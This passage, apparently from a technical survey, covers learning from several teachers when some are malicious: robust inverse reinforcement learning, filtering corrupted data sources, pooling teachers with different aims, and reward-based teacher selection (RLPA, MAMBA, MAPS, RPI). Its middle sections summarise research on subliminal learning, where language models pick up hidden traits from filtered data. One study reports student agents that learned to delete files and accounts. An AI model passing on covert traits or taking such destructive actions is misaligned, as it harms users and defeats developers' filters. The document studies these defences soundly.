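where $J(\pi, w)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under weights $w$. Huang and colleagues give an example with two consistent rewards. The teacher's policy earns 100 under one and 70 under the other, while the only alternative earns 90 under both. A learner that copies the teacher may end up with 70, whereas the worst-case method takes the alternative and is sure of 90.

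This helps only if a good compromise exists. In the two-exit maze, the best worst-case return is still 5. If each junction also had a third exit that the learner knew was worth 0.8 points in both worlds, the learner could earn 8 in either world without finding out which teachers are malicious.

The method assumes that every teacher is nearly optimal, so it has no protection against malicious ones. Each teacher removes from $W$ the rewards under which that teacher would perform badly, so a malicious teacher can remove the true reward. If the learner trusted both plans in the maze, any margin below 10 points would rule out both worlds.

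Planning for the lowest return can also be too cautious. Suppose that policy X earns 100 under one reward and 10 under another, while policy Y earns 20 and 15. The worst-case rule picks Y to gain 5 points under the second reward, at a possible cost of 80 under the first. Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the largest regret instead, which is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible under the same reward:

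$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in R} \Big( \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r) - J(\pi, r) \Big).$$

If X and Y are the only options, X has a largest regret of 5 and Y of 80, so this rule picks X.

Zhou and Li's set $R$ contains the rewards under which the teacher does well, though not necessarily best. Their guarantee requires that $R$ include a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, and that at least one policy have low regret under every reward in $R$. They expect this to hold more easily for tasks that a policy either passes or fails. The teacher must still be good enough for the right reward to be in $R$.

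### What knowing the sources adds

Even when fewer than half of the teachers are bad, pooling their data leaves a minimum error roughly proportional to the corrupted share. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that a learner can remove this minimum if it knows which source supplied each sample.

Their theorem covers ordinary prediction tasks with $N$ sources of $m$ samples each. It has three main conditions:

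- The honest sources draw their samples independently from the same distribution.
- The corrupted share of sources, $\alpha$, is below one half. The adversary may change those sources' data at will and may know everyone's data and the learning method.
- As the data grow, the measured error of every rule the learner might choose approaches its true error, uniformly over all the rules.

For many common sets of rules, and for corrupted sources fixed in advance, the learner's error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most the order of

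$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $k$ is the number of honest sources. Both terms shrink to zero as $m$ grows. If the adversary picks the sources after seeing all the data, $\alpha$ in the second term becomes $\alpha^{1/4}$.

The proof uses a filter that compares sources. The distance between data sets $S_i$ and $S_j$ is

$$d(S_i, S_j) = \max_{h} \big| \hat R_i(h) - \hat R_j(h) \big|,$$

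where $\hat R_i(h)$ is the error of rule $h$ on data set $S_i$. The learner keeps every source that lies within a threshold of at least half of the others, then trains on all the data it has kept. With enough samples, honest sources lie close together and pass the filter. A corrupted source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, because honest sources are in the majority, and so it cannot shift the result far.

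Pooling the data first loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner that merges the sources, some task and attack make the error exceed $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with probability greater than 5%, however large $m$ and $N$ are. With 30% of sources corrupted, this error threshold is about 5%.

Recruiting more teachers is also no substitute for more data from each one. The table gives the upper bound for $\alpha = 0.3$, ignoring constants and logarithms:

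| Sources | Samples from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.002 |

A separate lower bound confirms that this is unavoidable. In some tasks, the error can exceed $\alpha/(8m)$ however many sources there are.

The filter could handle the side branch, where counting votes failed. The three malicious teachers took the wrong action there in all 300 of their runs, so this wrong action makes up 10% of their decisions. A policy that acts correctly in the branch therefore has an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher on their data than on the honest teachers' data. With enough data per teacher, the threshold falls below that gap, and the filter removes all three malicious teachers.

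Attackers can stay below the threshold by entering the branch in only a few runs, which keeps their data close to everyone else's. The theorem still holds, but like other guarantees about average error, it doesn't rule out a backdoor. It also doesn't account for the computation required, and finding the maximum over all rules may be impractical for a neural network. For imitation, the theorem limits the error only on states drawn from the teachers' distribution, so the learner's own mistakes can still compound.

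The condition that honest sources share one distribution is also hard to meet. Honest teachers who work in different places or have different goals can produce very different data.

### Honest teachers who disagree

Teachers who disagree are following different policies, but none of them is necessarily at fault. Suppose seven drivers prefer speed and three prefer safety. A filter that keeps teachers who resemble the majority would discard the three careful drivers, although they have made no mistake.

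Pooling data from teachers with different aims can also go wrong. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from one driver who values speed and another who values safety. The trained policy drives fast in some states and cautiously in others, so it serves neither aim consistently.

They prove the problem with a task that has one state and three actions, which earn separate rewards for two aims:

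| Action | First aim | Second aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

One teacher always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2. Each teacher's policy is on the Pareto front, meaning no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. Behaviour cloning on equal amounts of their data takes each action half the time and averages 1/2 on both aims. Action 3 scores higher than this on both aims, and behaviour cloning would still fall short of it with unlimited data from these teachers.

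Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose MA-BC, which trains one policy per teacher while sharing as much data as possible. It finds the states in which teachers took different actions, then trains each policy on its own teacher's data plus everyone's data from states with no observed conflict. If two drivers agree in 950 of 1,000 states, each has to supply enough data for only the other 50. This saves a lot of data only if the teachers visit similar states. In three small simulated tasks, a single policy cloned from the pooled data never reached the Pareto front, while MA-BC reached it with less data than cloning each teacher separately.

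MA-BC doesn't find action 3, though, because neither teacher demonstrated it. Each of its two policies earns 1 on one aim and 0 on the other, so a developer still has to choose between them. Finding the compromise requires some knowledge of the rewards, as with the third exit in the maze.

The method also assumes that every teacher is on the Pareto front. If only a malicious teacher has visited a state, no conflict appears there, and MA-BC gives that teacher's action to every policy. Demonstrations alone may not show whether an unusual teacher has a different aim, lacks skill or means harm. A developer may have to ask what each teacher was trying to do.

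### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspection can also fail when every demonstration is correct and the teachers seem to agree. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can pick up another model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. The teacher is a copy of a base model with an added trait, such as a preference for owls. It writes number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A fresh copy of the base model then trains on what remains. As a control, another copy trains on data from a teacher without the trait.

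van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 filtered sequences per teacher. They also tried new traits, including a preference for a particular politician. One version of the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him, compared with 0.06% for the control.

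Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher told to love pandas from those written by a control teacher. It ranked a panda sequence above a control sequence 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The two sets of numbers must differ statistically, because the students learned different things from them, but the difference was too subtle for this classifier to detect reliably.

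Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model for the trait to transfer. A likely reason is that the trait and the number habits are linked inside the model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student copies a steering vector, which is a fixed shift in a model's internal activity. An instruction to love owls produces roughly such a shift, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the love of owls. In a different model, the same change in the numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

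The student may learn the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model.

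### How general the effect is

In the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called rank. In their tests, the effect was usually strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on whether the student was tested with the same opening instructions used in training. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned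 wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

These results make subliminal learning an unreliable way to attack a model, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models that they trained through a service whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait reaches the first student, it fades only slowly as each student teaches the next.

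In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. In ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the teacher was instead trained in the same format to prefer reversible actions, its students did so in 6.9% of trials, so the format explains only part of the increase.

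The difference remained when the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect. The students destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the format control and 6.4% for the original model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three training runs behind the 35.5% average ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some transfer also occurred between model families, though not in every run.

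A second check, by another language model, removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the bias did not fall. Filtering may even have helped to transmit the bias. The keyword filter discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the selection of tasks that remained could itself carry information. The plans also differed from the original model's in length and style, and Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias. It is therefore less clear that these plans are unrelated to the trait than it is for number sequences.

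### Looking beyond the data

Testing the student on a trusted set of number sequences would not expose a love of owls, because the student continues them normally. Testers have to try other tasks, which is difficult if they don't know what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that earlier detection methods require knowledge of the trait, and tries to detect subliminal learning without that knowledge. Amjith and colleagues examine the student's weights instead. They translate the changes made by training into words, which identified nearly every student's trait.

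Several independent teachers can also help if they share the useful behaviour but not the unwanted trait. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model on each source's data, then trains a new student on answers the models generate together. For each possible next token, one version compares every model's probability with the base model's. If all the models raised the probability, it uses the smallest increase, and if all of them lowered it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability.

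In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One source's number sequences also carried a preference for pandas, and the other's carried a preference for eagles. The final student added the joke to 86% of its answers, but its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the base model's.

The method also worked when three of four sources contained bad medical advice. All four taught the student to recognise what users were asking for, and it learned this well. Across the three mixtures of good and bad sources that Narang and colleagues tested, the student gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of its answers. This is consistent with the one-half limit, because the rule isn't used to determine which side is right. A single good source can block a change, and in the maze, where half of the teachers go each way, the student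 would learn neither plan.

Requiring every source to agree also lets one bad or incomplete source block something useful. Narang and colleagues therefore tested a looser rule that requires three of the four sources to agree. It recovered a habit that one source had left out, but when three sources contained bad medical advice, 36 of 80 answers were bad. A developer who relaxes the rule needs to know how many sources might share a fault. Even the strict rule fails if one attacker supplies all the data under different names. Narang and colleagues have not tested sources that adapt their data to the rule.

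## Choosing among teachers by the reward they earn

A learner that sees the environment's reward can settle the tie between plan A and plan B in the maze by trying each plan once. It doesn't need to infer skill from agreement between teachers, as ILEED does, so it can succeed even when most of its teachers are bad. The methods below need teachers that can act on request, such as existing control programs, so recordings alone are not enough. Researchers developed and tested these methods for unskilled teachers, not attackers, and the methods' guarantees assume that each teacher follows a fixed policy.

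### Mixing the teachers or picking one

The simplest way to combine teachers is a fixed mixture, in which the learner follows a randomly drawn teacher at each step, but one bad teacher can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose nine of ten teachers in the maze always choose correctly, the tenth always chooses wrongly, and a wrong exit ends the run. The mixture then averages 5.9 points out of 10, and in a maze with 100 junctions it averages 9 out of 100. Multiplying the teachers' action probabilities doesn't work either, because if two teachers always take different actions, every action gets probability zero.

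The learner can instead look for the teacher with the highest average reward and follow that one. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) gives an algorithm, RLPA, that does this while losing little reward during the search. For each teacher, RLPA adds an allowance for uncertainty to the average reward seen so far, then follows the teacher with the highest total. The allowance shrinks as the learner sees more of that teacher, so a bad teacher's total falls and the learner switches to another.

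A teacher normally stays in control until its total number of steps has doubled, but the algorithm drops it if its rewards fall too far below the earlier estimate. From time to time the algorithm starts a new trial, twice as long as the last, and brings back every teacher, including any it dropped by mistake.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the reward lost compared with following the best teacher from the start. Let $\mu^+$ be the best teacher's average reward per step, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $K$ the number of teachers. With high probability, the regret after $T$ steps is

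$$T\mu^+ - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = O\big(\sqrt{TK} + K\big),$$

ignoring logarithms. The average loss per step therefore shrinks toward zero, and the bound has no term for the number of states or actions. Its constants are large, however. With four teachers, rewards between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the full bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 50 million steps.

The learner loses less reward ruling out a teacher that is clearly bad. If the best teacher earns $\Gamma$ more per step than the next best, a second bound on the regret grows only as $\log T/\Gamma$. With two teachers, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the bound on lost reward by a factor of 5 and the bound on time spent with the worse teacher by a factor of 25. These bounds assume that the best teacher can reach the same long-run average from any state, which excludes tasks in which a bad teacher can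 do permanent damage while the learner tests it.

Azar and colleagues tested RLPA on square grids where two of the four movement commands usually failed. Each of the four teachers was a policy suited to a different pair of working commands. Over 100,000 steps, RLPA's loss hardly depended on the size of the grid, while the loss of UCRL2, a general reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no teachers, was higher on larger grids. A third algorithm, which had complete models of the four possible environments, did better than RLPA on small grids but worse on large ones.

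*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) also applies regret to a program that chooses an agent for each task. The program scores each agent by its reward minus a weighted "alignment cost". If the weight is 1, an agent that earns 10 points with an alignment cost of 6 scores lower than one that earns 8 with an alignment cost of 1. The program can therefore pass over an agent that earns high rewards in an unacceptable way, as long as it can learn the alignment costs.

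### Two mediocre teachers who are optimal together

Even a learner that picks the best teacher can earn less than one that switches between teachers. The appendix of *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* gives an example with a branching tree, where one teacher always goes left and the other always goes right. Each teacher earns 1/2. A learner that switches between them once can earn 3/4, and one that switches twice can earn 1, the highest possible reward.

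The simplest tree with these payoffs has three decisions. Four of its eight endpoints pay nothing, and the other four pay as follows:

| Path | Switches | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right, right, right | 0 | 1/2 |
| Left, right, right | 1 | 3/4 |
| Left, right, left | 2 | 1 |

The teachers' returns are equal, so comparing returns gives no reason to prefer either teacher or to switch between them. Their value functions, however, differ after the first move. After one move to the left, the value is 1/2 for the left-going teacher and 3/4 for the right-going teacher. After a further move to the right, it is 1 for the left-going teacher and 3/4 for the right-going teacher. A learner that compares the teachers' values in each state can find both switching points.

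### Following the best teacher in each state

The same paper turns this idea into a benchmark for its learning method, MAMBA (Max-aggregation of Multiple Baselines). If $V^k(s)$ is the value function of teacher $k$, the benchmark is the highest value that any single teacher offers in each state:

$$f^{\max}(s) = \max_{k} V^k(s).$$

The max-following policy finds the teacher with the highest value in the current state and takes that teacher's action. It then compares the teachers again in the next state. To prove that this does at least as well as every teacher, the paper measures each action against a prediction $f$ of future reward. The advantage of action $a$ is

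$$A^f(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + f(s')\big] - f(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A positive advantage means that the action turns out better than $f$ predicted. The state here includes the number of steps left, and $f$ is zero once the run ends.

When these advantages are added up over a run, the $f(s')$ from each step cancels the $-f(s)$ from the next. Only the rewards and the first prediction remain. Averaging over runs gives the performance difference lemma:

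$$J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^f(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A policy whose average advantage is nonnegative in every state therefore earns at least what $f$ predicted. The same argument works from any other starting state.

It remains to check the advantage of max-following when $f$ is $f^{\max}$. Suppose that teacher $k$ is the best in state $s$, so the policy takes that teacher's action. Since $f^{\max}(s')$ is at least $V^k(s')$ in every next state,

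$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + f^{\max}(s')\big] - f^{\max}(s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + V^k(s')\big] - V^k(s) = 0.$$

The right-hand side is zero because a teacher's value is defined as its expected next reward plus its expected value afterwards. Max-following therefore earns at least $f^{\max}(s)$ from every state $s$, which is at least as much as any teacher earns from there.

The result can still fall well short of the best combination. Suppose that teacher A chooses correctly only at the first five junctions of the maze and teacher B only at the last five. At the second junction, A would earn 4 more points and B would earn 5, so max-following follows B, who gets junctions two to five wrong. It scores 5 or 6, depending on which teacher it follows at the first junction, while the best combination would score 10. This happens because $f^{\max}$ is calculated as if one teacher will finish the run,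 so it doesn't include the benefit of switching later.

MAMBA's benchmark is therefore a different policy, max-aggregation, which takes the action with the highest advantage over $f^{\max}$. Its advantage is at least as high as that of max-following in every state, so it has the same guarantee. It also scores 10 in the maze with teachers A and B. Both exits lead to the same next junction, so the policy picks the exit that earns the point, and it would score 10 even if every teacher were bad. The teachers' values matter when an action leads to reward only later. In the tree, max-aggregation goes left at the start because the best value is 3/4 on the left and 1/2 on the right, and it earns 1. Max-following has a tie at the start and earns only 1/2 if it goes right.

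Max-aggregation can also improve on a teacher who is the best everywhere, whereas max-following would just copy that teacher. But neither policy is always better than the other. In a second tree from the appendix, the best value after one step is 0.7 on the left and 0.75 on the right. Max-aggregation goes right and earns 0.75, while max-following goes left and reaches the best endpoint.

### What a bad teacher changes

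With exact values, adding a teacher can't lower $f^{\max}$, because it is a maximum over all the teachers. If the new teacher is no better in any state than the best of the others, $f^{\max}$ stays the same and max-aggregation chooses the same actions. One good teacher among a thousand bad ones therefore gives the same guarantee as that teacher alone, and methods that rely on majorities have no comparable result.

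However, a new teacher can lower the learner's actual return while raising the guarantee. Suppose the path right, left, right in the first tree has a reward of 0.8, and a third teacher always takes it. The best value on the right is now 0.8, more than the 3/4 on the left, so max-aggregation goes right. Its return falls from 1 to 0.8, while the guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A malicious teacher could use such a path to draw the learner away from a better one, but the learner would still earn at least as much as the best honest teacher does alone.

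### Learning the values from test runs

In practice the learner doesn't know the teachers' values. MAMBA trains a neural network to estimate them for each teacher, and repeats four steps:

1. The learner starts a run with its own policy and acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. A randomly chosen teacher takes over and finishes the run.
3. The learner uses the rewards that the teacher earned to update its estimate of that teacher's value.
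4. The learner completes another run alone and adjusts its policy, making actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

As in DAgger, the teachers act in states that the learner reaches, but MAMBA does not copy their actions and does not need to see them. A bad teacher influences these updates only through $\hat f^{\max}$, the highest of the networks' estimates in each state.

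The update can also look more than one step ahead. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how much later steps count:

$$\hat A_\lambda(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H} \lambda^{\tau-t}\big[r_\tau + \hat f^{\max}(s_{\tau+1}) - \hat f^{\max}(s_\tau)\big].$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the learner makes a one-step improvement on the teachers. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimates for later states cancel out and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Values in between let the learner improve further on its teachers but make the updates noisier.

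For $N$ rounds of training, the guarantee for the best policy found is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_n J(\pi_n)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[f^{\max}(s_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_N - \epsilon_N\big] - O\big(\beta + \sqrt{\nu/N}\big).$$

Here $\Delta_N$ is the gain from looking ahead, which is never negative, and $\epsilon_N$ is the loss if the learner cannot represent the benchmark policy. The updates have variance $\nu$ and bias $\beta$, the systematic error that wrong value estimates cause. More rounds average out the variance but not the bias, which falls only if the value estimates improve.

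### How an overrated teacher gets in

Choosing the teacher with the highest estimated reward favours teachers whose estimates are too high. Suppose that ten teachers would each earn a reward of 5 from some state, and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 6.5. A bad teacher can also have the highest estimate, especially in a state where the learner has rarely tested it. The learner then tries to reach that state, expecting a reward that no teacher can earn there.

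A high $\lambda$ limits the damage. If the estimate for the next state is 5 points too high, the action that leads there looks 5 points too good when $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the following term subtracts nine tenths of the error, leaving 0.5 points. This protection depends on the error being confined to one state. If the estimates are 5 points too high for every remaining state in a long run, the leftover parts of the errors add up to almost the full 5 points.

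An extra bad teacher does no harm when the teachers' values are known exactly, but when they are estimated, the learner may overrate it. It also uses up test runs that could go to other teachers. In MAMBA's two simpler experiments, the teachers completed four runs per round in total, so with eight teachers, each averaged one run every two rounds.

*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) gives an algorithm, MaxIteration, that learns an approximate max-following policy from a limited number of value estimates. It requests one approximate value function per teacher at each step of the task, so ten teachers and 100 steps take on the order of 1,000 requests. In states where all these estimates are accurate, the learned policy follows a teacher whose true value is close to the highest available. The analysis must exclude runs that pass through any other state, and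 a large error in the estimate for one teacher is enough to rule out a state.

### MAMBA's results with weak teachers

The experiments on MAMBA used partly trained neural networks as teachers in four simulated control tasks. Some of the teachers were very poor. In CartPole, a balancing task that lasts up to 1,000 steps, the best teacher scored 87 and the worst scored 9.

| Task | Best teacher | Worst teacher |
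|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 87 | 9 |
| Double inverted pendulum | 4,244 | 2,440 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,726 | 1,395 |
| Ant | 1,051 | 776 |

The experiments compared MAMBA with ordinary reinforcement learning and with AggreVaTeD, an earlier method that improves on a single teacher. In HalfCheetah and Ant, both imitation methods started from a clone of the best teacher. With $\lambda = 0.9$, MAMBA greatly outperformed the other two methods in all four tasks, even with just one teacher. Adding strictly weaker teachers to the best one often improved the results further, presumably because a teacher with a low return can still be useful in some states.

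The gain from extra teachers was smaller in the more complex tasks. With a stronger set of teachers in CartPole and the double pendulum, adding teachers beyond a certain number made the learner worse. The researchers attribute this to the fixed number of test runs, since each added teacher left fewer runs for estimating the others' values.

Another CartPole test presented the teachers in random order, so the learner could get an extremely bad one. With a single randomly chosen teacher, MAMBA learned more slowly than reinforcement learning without any teacher. With several, it clearly outperformed both competitors, probably because at least one of them was likely to be a reasonable teacher. According to the paper, teachers still need some meaningful behaviour and can't act completely at random. If every teacher fails equally from every state, $f^{\max}$ contains no information about which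 states are worth reaching.

### Choosing which teacher to test

MAMBA tests all its teachers equally often, however badly they perform. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, changed this in a method called MAPS. When the learner hands over in state $s$, MAPS picks the teacher

$$k_\star = \arg\max_k \left[\hat V^k(s) + \sqrt{\frac{2H^2\log(2/\delta)}{N_k(s)}}\,\right],$$

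where $N_k(s)$ is the number of runs that teacher $k$ has already finished from that state, and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of error. As in RLPA, the added term gives little-tested teachers a chance. An overrated teacher is likely to get the next test, and its poor result then pulls the estimate down. In tasks with continuous states, where the learner seldom sees exactly the same state twice, MAPS trains several networks for each teacher and uses their disagreement as the added term.

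The theory counts how many visits to a state the learner needs to identify the best teacher there. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap in value between teacher $k$ and the best one, or between the best and the runner-up if $k$ is the best. MAPS needs on the order of

$$K + H^2 \log(K/\delta) \sum_k \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}$$

visits. Liu and colleagues give a bound for uniform testing that is about $K$ times as large, but this overstates the difference. Their own proof for uniform testing also works with the sum of the $1/\Delta_k^2$ replaced by its largest term. If nine of ten teachers are all 1 point worse than the best, the two methods then need about the same number of visits. If one rival is 1 point worse and the other eight are 5 points worse, MAPS needs about a quarter as many. Choosing whom to test therefore saves the most when most teachers are clearly bad. The theorem also assumes a bonus whose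 size depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

The experiments covered four simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cheetah-run, Cartpole-swingup, Pendulum-swingup and Walker-walk. Each task had three teachers, saved at different stages of training. With the same number of steps in the environment, MAPS outperformed MAMBA, ordinary reinforcement learning and the best teacher in every task except Walker-walk. In a Cheetah-run experiment with one bad, one mediocre and one good teacher, MAPS soon tested the good one most often, while MAMBA kept testing all three about equally.

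Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value estimates explain the exception. The Walker-walk teachers were relatively good, so their runs may have contained few of the awkward states that a beginner reaches. An extended version, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to hand over to a teacher. The learner keeps acting until it reaches a state where the value of the most promising teacher is uncertain enough to be worth testing. This improved results in Cheetah-run, but the uncertainty threshold needs careful tuning because the learner may never call a teacher if it is too high.

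### Adding the learner to the set

Both MAMBA and MAPS measure progress only against the teachers, which can hold back a learner that has become better than them. Suppose that a left turn at a fork leads to a prize of 10 points that takes skill to collect, and a right turn leads to a guaranteed 1 point. If every teacher fails to collect the prize, $f^{\max}$ is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. A one-step improvement then favours the right turn, even if the learner could collect the prize half the time.

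Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, solved this by treating the learner as one more teacher. Their method, RPI (Robust Policy Improvement), uses the benchmark

$$f^{+}(s) = \max\big(f^{\max}(s),\, V^{\pi_n}(s)\big),$$

where $\pi_n$ is the learner's policy in round $n$. At the fork, the learner's own value of 5 replaces the 0 on the left, so the left turn becomes the better choice. In states where the learner is better than every teacher, it improves on its own value and stops imitating. Elsewhere it continues to learn from the best teacher. The benchmark is never lower than MAMBA's, and it rises as the learner improves.

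To decide whether a teacher or the learner finishes a test run, RPI compares an optimistic estimate of each teacher's value with a pessimistic estimate of the learner's, so teachers get tested unless the learner is clearly better. It is more cautious when it computes the benchmark. It trains five networks for each teacher, and if their estimates for the highest-valued teacher have a standard deviation above a threshold, it uses the learner's value instead.

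Liu and colleagues measured how much this threshold matters. The table shows the average return after 100 rounds:

| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 253 | 291 | 251 | 53 | 81 |
| Walker | 329 | 402 | 253 | 32 | 38 |
| Cartpole | 446 | 670 | 395 | 302 | 303 |
| Pendulum | 34 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 52 |

A threshold of 0 effectively removes the teachers' values from the benchmark, so that column is close to plain reinforcement learning. In Cheetah, Walker and Cartpole, using the teachers cautiously raised the return, although the gain in Cheetah is within the error margins. The learner did much worse when it trusted even very uncertain estimates than when it ignored the teachers, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that overrated teachers do harm. Pendulum is the exception, perhaps because it gives a reward only when the pole is nearly upright.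 A learner that rarely sees any reward has more to gain from rough estimates of where the teachers would find it.

The threshold doesn't catch every error, since five networks trained on the same unrepresentative runs can agree on a wrong value. In one Cheetah test, a mediocre teacher helped RPI more than a nearly optimal one. Liu and colleagues think the better teacher's runs lacked the bad states a beginner reaches, so the networks misjudged that teacher's value in those states. MAPS also benefited from better estimates. When the researchers roughly doubled its data with extra recordings of the teachers, its performance doubled in Cheetah and Pendulum and rose by about 20% in Cartpole and 10% in Walker.

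Using optimistic and pessimistic estimates instead of plain averages to choose who finishes a run also raised the total return over the four tasks by 40%, from 1,014 to 1,418. But Cartpole accounts for 316 of the 404 extra points, and Pendulum for only half a point.

The main comparison used the four control tasks and four robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark (closing a window, closing a drawer, opening a faucet and pressing a button). Each task again had three teachers of differing quality. RPI was compared with MAMBA, MAPS, ordinary reinforcement learning, a version of MAMBA with $\lambda = 0$, and a method that uses imitation for the first half of training and reinforcement learning for the second. RPI achieved the highest return in all eight tasks. In further tests where the robot-arm tasks gave frequent rewards, it was best in every task except pressing the button.

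### Tests with very poor teachers or none

Liu and colleagues also made the robot-arm tasks harder by giving a reward only for complete success. With good teachers, RPI, MAPS and MAMBA all did about three times as well as ordinary reinforcement learning at pressing the button. With a bad teacher, RPI still outperformed MAPS and MAMBA at opening the faucet, and it outperformed both of them and reinforcement learning at closing the window. With no teachers in Pendulum, RPI did about as well as the reinforcement learning method it builds on.

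According to Liu and colleagues, MAMBA and MAPS would keep imitating even if every teacher were adversarial, which would hold the learner back. They argue this from the form of the two methods and did not test it. All the bad teachers in their experiments were programs saved partway through training, which were trained for the task but fail at it. An attacker could perform well to earn a high value estimate and then change its policy, and the learner's estimate would still describe the old policy.

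## When a reward signal helps and when it does not

With a sound reward and enough trials, a learner can find one good teacher among any number of bad ones, so it does not need most of the teachers to be honest. But the trials use resources, and bad teachers act during them. The learner also learns nothing about situations the trials leave out, and the reward itself may be wrong or falsified.

### The cost of ranking teachers

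Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the best of ten teachers averages 0.1 more than the runner-up. Single episodes vary, so the learner averages $n$ episodes from each teacher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, limits the chance that an average $\hat\mu$ lies $t$ or more from its true value $\mu$:

$$P\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

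The best teacher is certain to come first if all ten averages are within 0.05 of the truth, which is half the gap. The chance that at least one average misses by more is at most ten times the bound for a single teacher. For 95% confidence, the learner therefore needs

$$20\,e^{-2n(0.05)^2} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 400}{0.005} \approx 1{,}198.$$

That is about 1,200 episodes per teacher and 12,000 in total. If an episode takes a robot one minute, the test takes 200 hours.

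For $K$ teachers, a gap of $\Delta$ and an allowed chance of error $\delta$, the learner needs $n \ge (2/\Delta^2)\ln(2K/\delta)$ episodes per teacher. The gap matters much more than the number of teachers. With a gap of 0.5, 48 episodes per teacher are enough, while a gap of 0.01 requires about 120,000. With 1,000 teachers and a gap of 0.1, the learner needs only about 2,100 episodes per teacher, even if 999 of them are bad, although the total exceeds two million. It can save episodes by dropping clearly bad teachers early, as RLPA and MAPS do.

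### Letting a malicious teacher act

A learner can't measure a teacher's return without letting the teacher act. If control passes to a randomly chosen teacher and three of ten are malicious, the malicious ones finish 30% of the episodes, or 3,600 in the test above. If a malicious teacher breaks the robot once in every 100 episodes, the developer should expect 36 breakages before the ranking is complete.

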